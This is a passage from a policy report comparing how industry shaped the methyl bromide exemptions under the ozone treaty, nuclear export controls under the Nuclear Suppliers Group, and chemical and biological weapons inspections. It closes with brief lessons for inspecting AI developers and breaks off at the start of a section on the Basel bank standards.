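The compromise depended on how much methyl bromide companies already held, and EPA would not publish the figure while a lawsuit over its disclosure continued. *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer*, by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reports that the group traced large stocks to three companies, which kept some of the gas in railway tank cars. Randolph notes evidence that the national stockpile was at least as large as the American exemption for 2005. EPA nevertheless allowed the full amount of new production and let users without an exemption buy from the stocks. EPA's *Other Regulatory Information* later defended the inventory as a "safety net" for the transition.

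The environmental group sued, arguing that EPA had ignored the parties' conditions on stocks and on reducing use. The group's expert estimated that the new production would cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers. In August 2006 the appeals court accepted that the group had a right to sue but ruled against it.

The Clean Air Act lets EPA exempt critical uses only as far as the Montreal Protocol allows. The act defines the protocol as the treaty plus its adjustments and any amendments in force, and both sides in the case agreed that the treaty parties' decisions on exemptions were not adjustments. The court found that the treaty text contained only an "agreement to agree", with no detailed conditions for the decisions to interpret. It held that what the parties agreed later was a political commitment that American judges could not enforce. Randolph gives the example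 of a ratified treaty on saving fuel. If officials from the member countries later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, nobody would think that American law had changed. The court also preferred to avoid the question of whether Congress can hand lawmaking to an international body, which treating the decisions as law would have raised.

Cotter (2008) argues that the ruling violates the separation of powers. The ruling stood, though, and the same court rejected a challenge to the 2007 exemptions, according to Wiley Rein (2008). Its practical effect was narrower than its reasoning suggests. EPA had kept to the tonnages that the parties approved and treated their other conditions as advice. In 2015 EPA was still proposing rules "to reflect consensus decisions of the Parties".

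Any accord that leaves thresholds, test methods or exemptions to later technical meetings faces the same difficulty in the United States. A regulator can turn a later decision into a rule that binds companies, as EPA did with the tonnages, but outsiders may be unable to force it to. The treaty's adjustments have a stronger legal basis because Congress included them in its definition of the protocol. The drafters of another accord could ask for similar wording, though the court did not decide how far Congress may accept future international decisions in advance.

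### The end of soil fumigation

American requests for exemptions fell every year, roughly halving for 2012 and again for 2013. NRDC credits the Obama administration, although the decline began under George W. Bush. By 2016 only Californian strawberry growers and producers of dry cured pork still had exemptions, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*. Most field fumigation in California stopped at the end of that year. American soil use took 24 years to wind down after methyl bromide was added to the treaty, whereas industrialised countries had nine years from the treaty's signing to stop making CFCs.

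Even these figures leave out some use. According to the California Department of Pesticide Regulation, growers in the state reported applying 2.7 million pounds (about 1,200 tonnes) of methyl bromide to fields in 2015, almost three times what the government had nominated for the whole country for 2014. The difference presumably came from old stocks or from a separate exemption for quarantine treatments, which stop pests from spreading through trade. That exemption has no end date and still allows some soil fumigation.

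### Private profit or the price of participation

Gareau, a sociologist, argues that the exemptions protected the market share of a few growers at the expense of everyone who depends on the ozone layer. In this view, the "market disruption" test changed the question from whether society needed a chemical to whether particular farmers would lose sales without it. The United States supported its case with research by agricultural economists at the University of California, Davis, which the California Strawberry Commission helped fund. C. S. Norman found in a 2005 study, which Gareau quotes, that growers would ultimately bear only a fraction of the costs estimated in the American nomination. The stockpile is stronger evidence for Gareau's criticism, because it suggests growers could have got through 2005 with little or no new production. The plant diseases in California are evidence against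 the broadest form of the criticism, because they gave some growers a real problem, though one of the two agencies reporting them was the state's agriculture department.

The best defence of the exemptions is that they kept the United States in the treaty. According to Morrissey, Bush and some members of Congress considered withdrawing. The head of the American delegation warned in Nairobi that refusing the exemptions could "shatter the fragile coalition" at home that supported international agreements. Gareau reads this as a threat to leave, although the quoted words don't amount to one. An American exit could have weakened the limits on CFCs and other chemicals that do far more damage per tonne.

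But leaving would also have hurt the United States, especially the companies that made methyl bromide, which would have lost the right to export it to countries in the treaty. Every year from 2004 to 2013, the United States accepted less than it had asked for and stayed in. The parties probably had to concede something to keep it in, but they could probably have conceded less. The concession also made it harder to get earlier cuts from developing countries, which were reluctant to accept them while rich countries kept their exemptions. The Montreal meeting put off a decision on those cuts.

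### What differed from the CFC case

The clearest difference is that DuPont could expect to sell replacements for CFCs once governments restricted them, while the makers of methyl bromide could expect only to lose sales. Users of both chemicals needed many different replacements, but an electronics firm could redesign its process once and repeat it in every factory, whereas a grower's results depended on the crop, the soil and the local pests.

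In the United States, EPA had been ready to move faster than the treaty on CFCs, but Congress forbade it to do so on methyl bromide, and the White House backed the growers. Foreign competition also differed from the CFC case. The treaty restricted trade in methyl bromide itself, but Californian strawberries still had to compete with those from China and Mexico, where farmers could legally use the chemical until 2015.

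Industry concentration cannot explain the different outcomes, because a handful of companies made each chemical. How easily emissions can be detected probably doesn't explain them either. Factory emissions of methyl bromide are harder to pick out in the air because oceans and forest fires also release it, but the dispute was over what governments openly allowed.

Several differences outside the six features could also have mattered. Earth Negotiations Bulletin observed that farmers were more numerous and often more vocal than chemical companies. No discovery as alarming as the ozone hole added pressure, and few environmental groups came to Nairobi. The treaty itself was also not quite the same in the two cases, because negotiators had written a looser exemption test for methyl bromide, partly in response to American farm interests.

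These explanations can be checked against Europe, where growers also used methyl bromide on strawberries and the makers had no more to gain from a ban. Yet European Union countries were permitted to produce about 4,000 tonnes for 2005, and their exemptions for 2007 were only about 700 tonnes. Over the same period, the American limit on new production and imports fell from 7,659 tonnes to about 5,100. The lack of a profitable substitute helps explain why the industry resisted, but the length of the delay seems to have depended more on how willing a government was to support its growers.

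## Nuclear exporters and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Governments that regulate nuclear exports have often owned, financed or promoted the exporting companies. Canada's reactor vendor in the 1970s was a state corporation, and so are the main Russian and Chinese vendors today. Private companies had state help too. In 1969 the president of Westinghouse, a leading American reactor maker, thanked the US Export-Import Bank for helping it win South Korea's first nuclear power plant, according to Multinational Monitor (1982). *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) recounts that in 1973 the West German chancellor, Willy Brandt, personally lobbied Yugoslavia's leader on behalf of Kraftwerk Union (KWU), a joint venture of Siemens and AEG. Any limit on nuclear exports therefore required governments to give up sales they were trying to win.

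### The fear of being undercut

Two kinds of plant matter most for weapons. An enrichment plant makes reactor fuel but can also make uranium for bombs, and a reprocessing plant separates plutonium from spent fuel. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 allows trade in nuclear equipment for peaceful use but requires safeguards on exports to countries without nuclear weapons. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

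Because buyers can turn to the supplier with the loosest conditions, a strict supplier loses orders mostly when its competitors are less strict. Two suppliers with equally good offers can each expect half of the orders. If only one insists on stricter safeguards, it may lose its half, but if both do, each can still expect half.

More suppliers make the problem worse. Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) argues that fewer countries can get what they need for a bomb when suppliers act as a cartel. A buyer who can choose any four of ten suppliers to bid against one another has 210 possible contests. India used such competition skilfully in the 1950s. It obtained a reactor design from Britain on better terms than France had offered, and let American officials know what the Soviet Union might provide. Gheorghe also cites evidence that an American company helped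 design India's reprocessing plant, apparently without needing a government licence.

Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier governments met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on which equipment required safeguards. They wanted to meet their obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty "on a basis of fair commercial competition" (Zangger Committee, 2026). Their list became known as the trigger list because exporting an item on it triggers safeguards. A buyer outside the treaty had to promise not to divert the material to weapons, accept IAEA safeguards on it, and re-export items only on similar terms. The list was not legally binding, but members exchanged notes declaring that they would apply it through their own export laws.

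The committee's list covered materials and equipment but left out technology, such as plant designs. France had refused to sign the NPT and did not take part. American officials warned in March 1974 that other suppliers might ignore the list if they expected France to sell the same items without safeguards, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

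### The London meetings

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, which used American heavy water. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, admitted to his Canadian counterpart that American safeguards had been "lousy". The United States then invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union to secret talks on nuclear exports.

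West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without France, so France could set conditions. Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone. The seven governments met in London in April 1975, and their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

They disagreed most about how much of a buyer's nuclear industry the safeguards should cover. Canada wanted "full-scope" safeguards, which apply to every nuclear facility in the buyer's country. France would accept safeguards only on the items supplied and the material produced with those items. The United States favoured the Canadian position but did not press it because it feared losing France.

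The group completed its guidelines in November 1975, using the narrower French version. Buyers of trigger list items had to promise not to make nuclear explosives, and suppliers agreed to use "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Unlike the Vienna list, the guidelines also covered technology. The IAEA published them in February 1978, partly because members wanted to dispel suspicions of a secret cartel. The group then did not meet regularly again until 1991 because its members still could not agree on full-scope safeguards.

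### Three contested sales

On 27 June 1975, two months after the first London meeting, West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with eight reactors over 15 years, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The deal was worth about 12 billion marks, and the German government expected it to create more than 100,000 jobs. KWU had much to gain as a newcomer. Its reactors derived from a Westinghouse design, and Westinghouse had suspended the licence in 1970 when KWU became a competitor, according to Gall (1976).

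American diplomats had asked the Germans to delay the sensitive technology but not the reactors. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 5604 From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany* records the German reply that Brazil would not buy the reactors without that technology. The Americans feared that other suppliers would soon have to offer the same technology as a "sweetener". In its defence, West Germany pointed to the safeguards agreement between Brazil and the IAEA, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *German Nuclear Export Policy and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

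Brazil asked for gas centrifuges to enrich uranium, but Britain and the Netherlands vetoed the sale. They could do so because they co-owned the technology with West Germany through a consortium called Urenco, whereas the London talks gave no member a veto over another's exports. West Germany instead offered an experimental enrichment process called the jet nozzle. German officials argued that the process used too much energy to be easily misused, but Bandarra notes that South Africa later used nozzle technology to make nuclear explosives. Brazil completed only one of the eight reactors. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, links the long delays partly to foreign pressure.

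South Korea's purchase was easier to stop. The country planned to buy a small reprocessing plant from the French company Saint-Gobain. According to a secret American report, President Park Chung-hee had already told scientists to build a bomb by 1977. An American official calculated that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three early bombs. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, reports that a French official saw little money in reprocessing sales and would not object to a cancellation if somebody reimbursed the company. The company had so far spent $4 million, according to *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*.

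Canada threatened to withhold the reactors that South Korea also wanted. American officials proposed warning Seoul that it would lose $249 million in credits for its second American reactor, according to a memorandum released by the National Security Archive. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

France took longer to give up selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant. In March 1976 its foreign minister argued that the sale was consistent with the London principles, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976). The argument was plausible, since the principles called for restraint and safeguards but did not ban such sales. In December France promised fuel to every buyer of its reactors, so that they would not need their own enrichment or reprocessing plants. The Press' *French nuclear decision* (1976) reported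 that the new policy would apparently not affect the contract with Pakistan.

By early 1977 France was willing to cancel its sale of a plant to Pakistan, according to a British government file, *Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (2023). When it withdrew in 1978, it refused to announce the decision because it feared controversy at home, as the History and Public Policy Program's *Smith-Jacomet Meeting* (1978) records. Pakistan began looking for another supplier, according to the Wilson Center's *US Embassy Paris cable 31540 to State Department* (1978). It eventually built its bomb with help from A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. France later agreed to pay compensation for the cancelled plant, according to another British file, *Pages 256-257 from FCO 177-540* (2023).

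The money at stake explains much of the difference between Brazil and South Korea. France risked a few million dollars on the South Korean sale, which it expected to recover, while West Germany risked its largest export order on the sale to Brazil. The buyers' alternatives mattered too. South Korea depended on American credits and troops, but Brazil had turned to Germany partly because American export restrictions had made its fuel supply unreliable. Money explains the Pakistani case less well, since France gave up a contract it had already signed. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing had become more worried about the spread of nuclear weapons, and the United States and Canada had kept pressing France.

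### How a guideline reaches a company

When the group adds an item to its guidelines, each member government is expected to put it on a national control list, which makes it illegal to export the item without a licence. A company has to work out whether its product fits the description on the list and, if it does, apply for a licence, naming the buyer and the intended use. Officials check the buyer against intelligence reports and earlier refusals, and may ask for a signed end-use statement. For reactors and other trigger list items, they also need assurances from the buyer's government.

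Export controls based on a list miss any goods left off it. In 1978 British officials learned that Pakistan was buying inverters, which change the frequency of an electric current and can drive the motors of gas centrifuges. Inverters also have ordinary industrial uses and were not on the trigger list. Britain prepared a general export control whose technical specifications covered an order Pakistan had already placed, according to *Page 121 from FCO 372113* (2023). Officials planned to present it as a general rule to limit the damage to relations with Pakistan.

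Many countries have since adopted catch-all clauses so that they don't have to write a new rule for each product. Under such a clause, a company needs a licence even for an unlisted item if it knows, or officials have told it, that the item is meant for a weapons programme. This makes the company partly responsible for knowing its customers. End use can also narrow a control. In November 2025 the Zangger Committee clarified that its members need to control heavy water only when it is for use in a nuclear reactor.

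### Iraq's European suppliers

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme with equipment and expertise from European companies, many of them German. Two former employees of MAN, a German company that had worked on centrifuges for Urenco, sold Iraq centrifuge designs. H+H Metalform, a small German firm, supplied machines that could shape metal into centrifuge parts. Much of what Iraq bought was general industrial equipment, which the trigger list did not cover.

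According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *What are the NSG Guidelines?*, the group had resumed regular meetings by 1992, when it adopted its dual-use guidelines. Members also made full-scope safeguards a condition for new nuclear sales, 17 years after Canada had proposed doing so.

Germany had already begun to tighten its export law, after learning in 1989 that a German company had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant. It raised the penalties for illegal exports, introduced a catch-all control and required companies exporting sensitive goods to make a senior manager personally responsible for compliance. In 1992 it set up a separate export licensing office and allowed customs investigators to intercept mail and telephone calls. These reforms addressed a weakness in the London guidelines, which specified what governments should control but did not prevent a government with a strong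 interest in exports from applying the controls loosely.

### The exemption for India

The full-scope safeguards condition kept India, which had never signed the NPT, out of most nuclear trade. In 2005 the George W. Bush administration offered to change this as part of a closer partnership with India. The US-India Business Council, which represents American companies trading with India, campaigned for the agreement in Congress, and the Indian government hired Washington lobbyists. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the condition, despite objections from Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, among others. Russia and France, which also wanted to sell reactors to India, supported the exemption.

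India could now import reactors and fuel for civilian plants while keeping its weapons and the facilities that supplied them outside safeguards. In return, it pledged to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. The National Security Archive calls the decision an exception that "haunts the nonproliferation regime".

The sales that followed disappointed American companies. India bought uranium from suppliers in Russia, Kazakhstan, France and Canada, and Russia's state-owned nuclear company started building more reactors at Kudankulam in southern India. Westinghouse and its French competitors held years of talks about large plants, but none had started building one by the end of 2024. A major obstacle was a 2010 Indian law that let a plant's operator seek compensation from its suppliers after an accident. India's parliament passed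 a replacement in December 2025.

The exemption is hard to use as evidence for the power of commercial lobbying. American companies lobbied for it, and the group changed its rule, but the Bush administration also wanted India as a partner against China and might have sought the exemption without their lobbying. Lantis, a political scientist, found that competition for market share shaped suppliers' offers of civilian nuclear assistance at least as much as strategic goals did. Because both motives favored the exemption, it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

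### China's reactors for Pakistan

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, after it had already supplied Pakistan with one reactor at Chashma and agreed to build a second. In 2010 it confirmed plans for two more. Pakistan had not accepted full-scope safeguards and, unlike India, had no exemption from the group's requirement for them. China argued that an agreement made before it joined the group covered the new reactors. The United States disagreed, since China had not mentioned them when it joined.

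China relied on the principle that the guidelines do not apply to existing contracts, a principle Kissinger had accepted in 1975 to bring France into the group. The group decides by consensus, so China could block any finding against it, and the reactors went ahead. China later built two much larger reactors near Karachi, which began commercial operation in 2021 and 2022. All of these plants are under IAEA safeguards, so the dispute was over whether China could sell them to a country with unsafeguarded facilities elsewhere. The Indian exemption also made it harder for the United States to insist on the rule.

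### The exporters' own principles

In 2011 the main reactor exporters outside China, including Westinghouse, Areva, GE Hitachi and South Korea's KEPCO, announced a set of Principles of Conduct. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, had organised the talks. The principles cover safety, security, the environment, compensation for accidents, non-proliferation and ethics. On non-proliferation, companies agree to consider a customer country's safeguards record and to favour reactor designs that make safeguards easier to apply.

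The principles are voluntary and set no penalties, and there is little public evidence that they changed a sale. Reactor vendors have their own reasons to avoid unlimited claims after an accident, so the companies' caution in India is weak evidence that they were following the principles' call for a sound liability system before signing a contract. Export licences already covered most of the non-proliferation commitments, so following the principles required little more of a company. No Chinese company signed the principles, and they did nothing to stop the sales to Pakistan.

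### Has the group slowed proliferation?

Gheorghe counts seven countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014. The rate fell from roughly one every four years to one every eight, then to one in 24 years. Gheorghe considers the Nuclear Suppliers Group the main cause of this decline, because it stopped buyers from using competition between suppliers to obtain enrichment and reprocessing plants. South Korea is the best individual example, although the United States and Canada relied on their own threats there and began making them before the group's guidelines were complete.

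Part of the fall would probably have happened anyway, since the great powers had all built their weapons by 1964. A reviewer for ISSF, a forum for security scholars, accepts that access to foreign suppliers matters but gives more credit to the wider growth of non-proliferation agreements, including the NPT and nuclear-weapon-free zones. North Korea and Iran obtained enrichment technology from Pakistan. Gheorghe treats this as a sign of the group's strength, because both countries had to go outside it, but it also shows that the group did not stop the most determined buyers.

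Critics who think the group defers to its largest members can point to France in 1975, the United States in 2008 and China after 2010. In each case the group needed a powerful member's consent and either weakened a rule or failed to apply it. French officials worried in 1975 about joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) notes a similar objection to proposals for a club of advanced states to control AI chips.

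Both views fit the record if they describe different parts of the trade. Members have mostly held back exports of enrichment and reprocessing plants, which brought in little money unless they helped to sell reactors. They have been much less willing to give up reactor sales. This matches the prediction of Downs and colleagues that states comply best with rules that require little of them. The rule was still useful because enrichment and reprocessing plants mattered most for weapons. Many countries outside the group also follow its guidelines, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

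### The six features in the nuclear export industry

1. Concentration: high for reactors and for enrichment and reprocessing plants, which only a few companies could build. It is low for dual-use goods, as Iraq's purchases from small engineering firms showed.
2. Gain from the rule: modest. Common conditions protected careful suppliers from being undercut, but no company could expect a new market like the one DuPont saw in CFC substitutes. West Germany's nuclear industry did support joining the NPT, because it feared losing access to foreign materials and markets.
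3. Substitute: partial. A supplier could sell a reactor with guaranteed fuel in place of an enrichment or reprocessing plant, but this did not satisfy a buyer who wanted independence or a bomb.
4. Visibility of breaches: good for a reactor, which takes years to build in the open, and poor for machine tools, components and designs.
5. Control of outside supply: fairly strong. The group grew from seven governments to 48, but Pakistan remained outside and could supply others.
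6. Power of the home regulator: strong in law, since a government can refuse a licence for any sale. Governments were less willing to use this power when they owned the exporter, financed the sale or wanted the buyer as an ally.

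## Chemical makers, drug makers and inspections for banned weapons

Export controls apply when a company wants to sell something abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, goes further by letting international inspectors into privately owned factories. Governments tried to agree on similar visits for the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty with no means of checking compliance, but the talks collapsed in 2001. Large American chemical companies had supported inspections of their own plants, but the US government rejected the biological protocol partly to protect companies' trade secrets.

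### Why chemical makers helped to write the rules

A ban on chemical weapons has to involve industry because many of their ingredients have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, can be turned into mustard gas in one reaction. The Office of Technology Assessment's study for Congress, *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), reports that some American companies lobbied successfully against Senate ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons. But during the Vietnam War, public anger over napalm and Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could damage their reputation.

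In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members owned more than 90 per cent of American chemical production capacity, began supporting a global ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made them, so they had no sales to lose. They also preferred to help write the treaty rather than receive a finished text from governments, and they knew that opposing it would look terrible.

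Chemical makers in different countries disagreed about inspections until a conference in Canberra in 1989. There they issued a statement that an Australian delegate called the global industry's first "on anything", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. Industry representatives then met the negotiators regularly in Geneva and helped to design the inspection procedures.

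In 1991 the Chemical Manufacturers Association and its foreign counterparts proposed wider inspections, with any plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients open to random checks. Most of the plants already facing inspection were in Western countries, so the change would have spread the burden to competitors elsewhere. Governments accepted only part of the proposal. The United States worried about exposing secret military sites, and some developing countries wanted to protect their young chemical industries.

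### What a plant declares and what inspectors do

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by their usefulness for weapons and their commercial importance. A fourth group covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. The table combines the rules described by the Office of Technology Assessment with figures for 2024 from OPCW (2025).

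| Group | Example | Yearly output that triggers a declaration | Notice of a routine inspection | Inspectable sites | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 grams | 24 hours | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne | 48 hours | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 120 hours | 374 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 for some types | 120 hours | 4,441 | 137 |

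A company reports to its own government, which passes the information to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. For a Schedule 2 chemical, the report covers how much the plant made, processed, used, imported and exported, and what it expects to do next year. A plant in the last group reports little more than its location and approximate output.

In a routine inspection, the team checks that the declaration is accurate and that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. It can stay for up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and 24 hours at a Schedule 3 plant. A government can also request a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not, in another member country if it suspects a violation. The challenged country gets as little as 12 hours' notice and cannot refuse.

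At the 2024 rate, inspectors would reach a typical plant in the last group about once every 32 years. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021, and 200 in 2024. Members have agreed to return to 241 in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*.

The 2024 inspections left no unresolved doubts about compliance, though 11 raised issues that needed further attention and 108 led to requests for fuller declarations. This is only moderate evidence that companies comply, because inspectors took samples at just six sites. Trade records are also unreliable, since the exporting and importing countries' figures differed for 567 of the 807 international transfers large enough to declare in 2023.

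The Syrian government committed the worst known violations since the treaty took effect, continuing to use chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. In January 2026 inspectors went to examine 75 undeclared cylinders in Syria but learned that the cylinders had disappeared, according to OPCW (2026). Syrian officials said they had reportedly gone to a scrapyard for destruction. Only 131 of the treaty's 193 parties report having laws that cover all its basic requirements.

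### Managed access and the trial inspections

Chemical companies worried most about losing trade secrets. The treaty protects these mainly through managed access, under which the host government negotiates with inspectors over the places, records and data they may see. A plant can cover sensitive equipment or close off an area, but the government must then try to address the inspectors' concern in another way. For example, inspectors might need to know that a reactor is not producing nerve agent, but not the temperature at which it makes a pesticide. For many routine inspections, a "facility agreement" negotiated in advance sets similar limits.

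The CMA tested these protections in seven full trial inspections at chemical facilities, according to a White House fact sheet reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC* (1997). The association concluded that they worked. But the National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) cites trials sponsored by the US government as a sign that companies would lose confidential information.

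Both sides made these claims while campaigning over ratification. The Office of Technology Assessment had reached a more cautious conclusion four years earlier. It thought that inspections might add only slightly to industrial espionage, because spies had many other methods, but that companies would need to prepare carefully.

### The 1997 campaign for ratification

The treaty's trade rules gave American companies another reason to want the Senate to ratify it. Members could export Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, and three years after the treaty took effect the same limit would apply to Schedule 2 chemicals. These limits, like the ozone treaty's trade measures, put pressure on governments to join. The United States had insisted on such sanctions during the negotiations, and they would affect its own companies if the Senate did not ratify the treaty.

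The CMA estimated that staying out of the treaty would put $500 million to $600 million a year of two-way trade at risk. This was equivalent to about 1 per cent of the industry's $60 billion in annual exports, so the loss would have mattered more to particular firms than to the industry as a whole. The association had also backed a ban for almost two decades by 1997, so the trade limits better explain why it lobbied so urgently that year than why it supported the treaty.

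Smaller companies were less enthusiastic. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), an executive of Dixie Chemical, a Houston company, agreed that rivals might copy its processes by seeing how it arranged its equipment. The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, objected that the CMA represented only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. Helms also quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who argued that large companies cope better with regulation and that this helps keep smaller competitors out.

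The Commerce Department replied that about 2,000 sites would have to file declarations, more than 90 per cent of them on a simple form. The heavier duties would fall on about 140 firms, most of them large CMA members, which weakens the suspicion that big companies wanted the treaty in order to burden small ones. Opponents' estimate that it might affect 8,000 American companies also looks far too high, since the OPCW counted only 5,502 declarable facilities worldwide in 2024. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

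### The failed protocol on biological weapons

The case for inspecting biological facilities was strong. The Soviet Union had employed more than 50,000 people in a secret weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, and the outside world learned the programme's extent from defectors. Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995, and their chairman, Tibor Tóth, issued a compromise draft in March 2001.

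The draft would have required governments to declare certain facilities, including biodefence sites and laboratories working with listed dangerous agents. Inspectors would have made "transparency visits" to randomly selected declared sites, even where nobody suspected a breach, and could have investigated specific accusations separately. Drug and biotechnology companies with declared sites would have had to report on them and host visits.

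Mahley set out the commercial objections when announcing the American rejection of the protocol in July 2001 (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). A plant's total capacity can reveal the size of a company's market and its likely profit, and the layout of the equipment can reveal why the plant is efficient. The draft let companies hide such things, but inspectors might infer them anyway. A company that hid a great deal could also look guilty, and a competitor could exploit this by making a false accusation. The company might then lose business before it could clear its name.

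The ambassador gave several other reasons. Almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant sites, which often changed. Most visits would take place in countries unlikely to be developing weapons. The draft could expose American biodefence research, and parts of it would face opposition in the Senate. Some governments wanted to use the talks to end export controls such as those of the Australia Group, whose members coordinate restrictions on goods useful for chemical and biological weapons.

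The convention still has no inspections. Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby think the convention is unlikely to be strengthened soon, according to CBW Magazine (2025).

### Did industry decide both outcomes?

Industry clearly influenced the chemical treaty, especially its inspection procedures. But Iraq's use of chemical weapons and the end of the Cold War had also given the talks new momentum, and presidents of both parties supported the treaty. When the companies' 1991 proposal conflicted with military secrecy, the US government put secrecy first. The Office of Technology Assessment considered military and intelligence secrets a much greater problem in the negotiations than commercial ones. Industry support probably made ratification easier, but it is hard to tell whether the treaty would have failed without it.

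The evidence that companies determined the outcome of the biological protocol is weaker. Mahley's statement shows that the government took commercial secrets seriously, but not how hard companies lobbied or whether their objections changed its decision. The main drug and biotechnology associations had supported the chemical treaty in 1997, so they were not opposed to inspections in principle. But they gave up little by supporting it, because its strictest rules covered only a few drug makers and it exempted many biological processes.

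The difficulty of detecting biological weapons work is a better explanation. George H. W. Bush's administration completed the chemical treaty, but in 1991, years before Tóth's draft existed, it blocked talks on a biological one because it thought international inspectors could not verify compliance. Chemical weapons ingredients usually come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, as Mahley pointed out, so an undeclared plant is itself suspicious. The contrast is only partial, since the United States had accepted random inspections of thousands of ordinary chemical plants.

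A change of president best explains the timing of the rejection. Bill Clinton's administration shared the doubts about verification but thought greater openness could still deter cheating, so it kept negotiating. George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft about six months after taking office. The Arms Control Association, which wanted the protocol, blamed that administration's "antipathy to arms treaties". The earlier refusal in 1991 suggests dislike of treaties was not the only reason.

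*The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004) argues that the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted definitions that could have protected illegal work, Iran and others demanded an end to export controls, and any of them could block a consensus. But more than 50 of the roughly 55 governments taking part had just endorsed Tóth's draft as the basis for a final decision, so agreement may have been closer than Ward suggests. Companies' objections probably made it easier for Washington to reject the protocol, but it could have done so without them because of doubts about verification and the need to protect biodefence secrets.

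### What managed access could mean for AI developers

Inspectors at an AI company would face a similar conflict over secrets. A developer's most valuable secrets include its training methods and its model weights, which are the numbers a model learns during training. Wasil and colleagues suggest that verifying an AI agreement may require access to code and data centres, but also that governments may have good reason to keep the weights of highly dangerous models secret.

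Managed access would let inspectors and the developer negotiate what the inspectors need to see. Inspectors could run agreed tests on the developer's computers and leave with the results but no copy of the weights. To check a limit on computing power, they might examine records of how long the chips ran, but not the training code. Outside evaluators already work inside some AI companies, but a binding accord would have to settle what a company must show even if it objects.

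AI would be harder to inspect than a chemical plant for at least two reasons. A chemical sample can show whether a banned substance is present, but no single test can establish that a model is safe. Stolen weights would also give a competitor a working model, whereas a glimpse of a reactor reveals only part of a process. Rules about measurable quantities, such as computing power, would therefore be easier to reconcile with secrecy than rules about how a company trains its models. The biological talks also suggest agreeing in advance on what a company may conceal, so that concealing it does not look like an admission of guilt.

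### The six features in the two industries

1. Concentration: mixed for chemicals, because large firms owned most of the capacity but thousands of plants had to report. It was low for biology, where relevant work took place in companies, universities and government laboratories.
2. Gain from the rule: modest for chemical makers, who protected their reputation and their access to export markets. Drug and biotechnology companies had no comparable gain in view.
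3. Substitute: largely unnecessary in both industries. Companies could keep making their legal products, so the main costs were paperwork, visits and the risk to trade secrets.
4. Visibility of breaches: moderate for chemicals, since weapons ingredients often need recognisable plants and leave traces that inspectors can sample. It was poor for biology, where small and ordinary facilities can hide weapons work.
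5. Control of outside supply: strong for the most dangerous chemicals, though seven parties still exported Schedule 3 chemicals to three non-parties in 2023. For biology it depended on national export controls, which some governments in the talks wanted to abolish.
6. Power of the home regulator: strong in both industries in the United States, which could obtain a warrant if a chemical company refused inspectors. The government was willing to use this power for the chemical treaty but would not accept the biological protocol.

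## Banks and the Basel capital standards

Bank supervisors have a harder task than chemical plant inspectors, who can compare a company's declaration with the equipment in front of them. Supervisors want to limit the risk that borrowers will not repay, and the bank that made the loans usually knows more about that risk than anyone else. Since 2007, regulators in many countries have let large banks estimate this risk themselves and use the estimates to calculate how much capital they need.

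### How a standard becomes law

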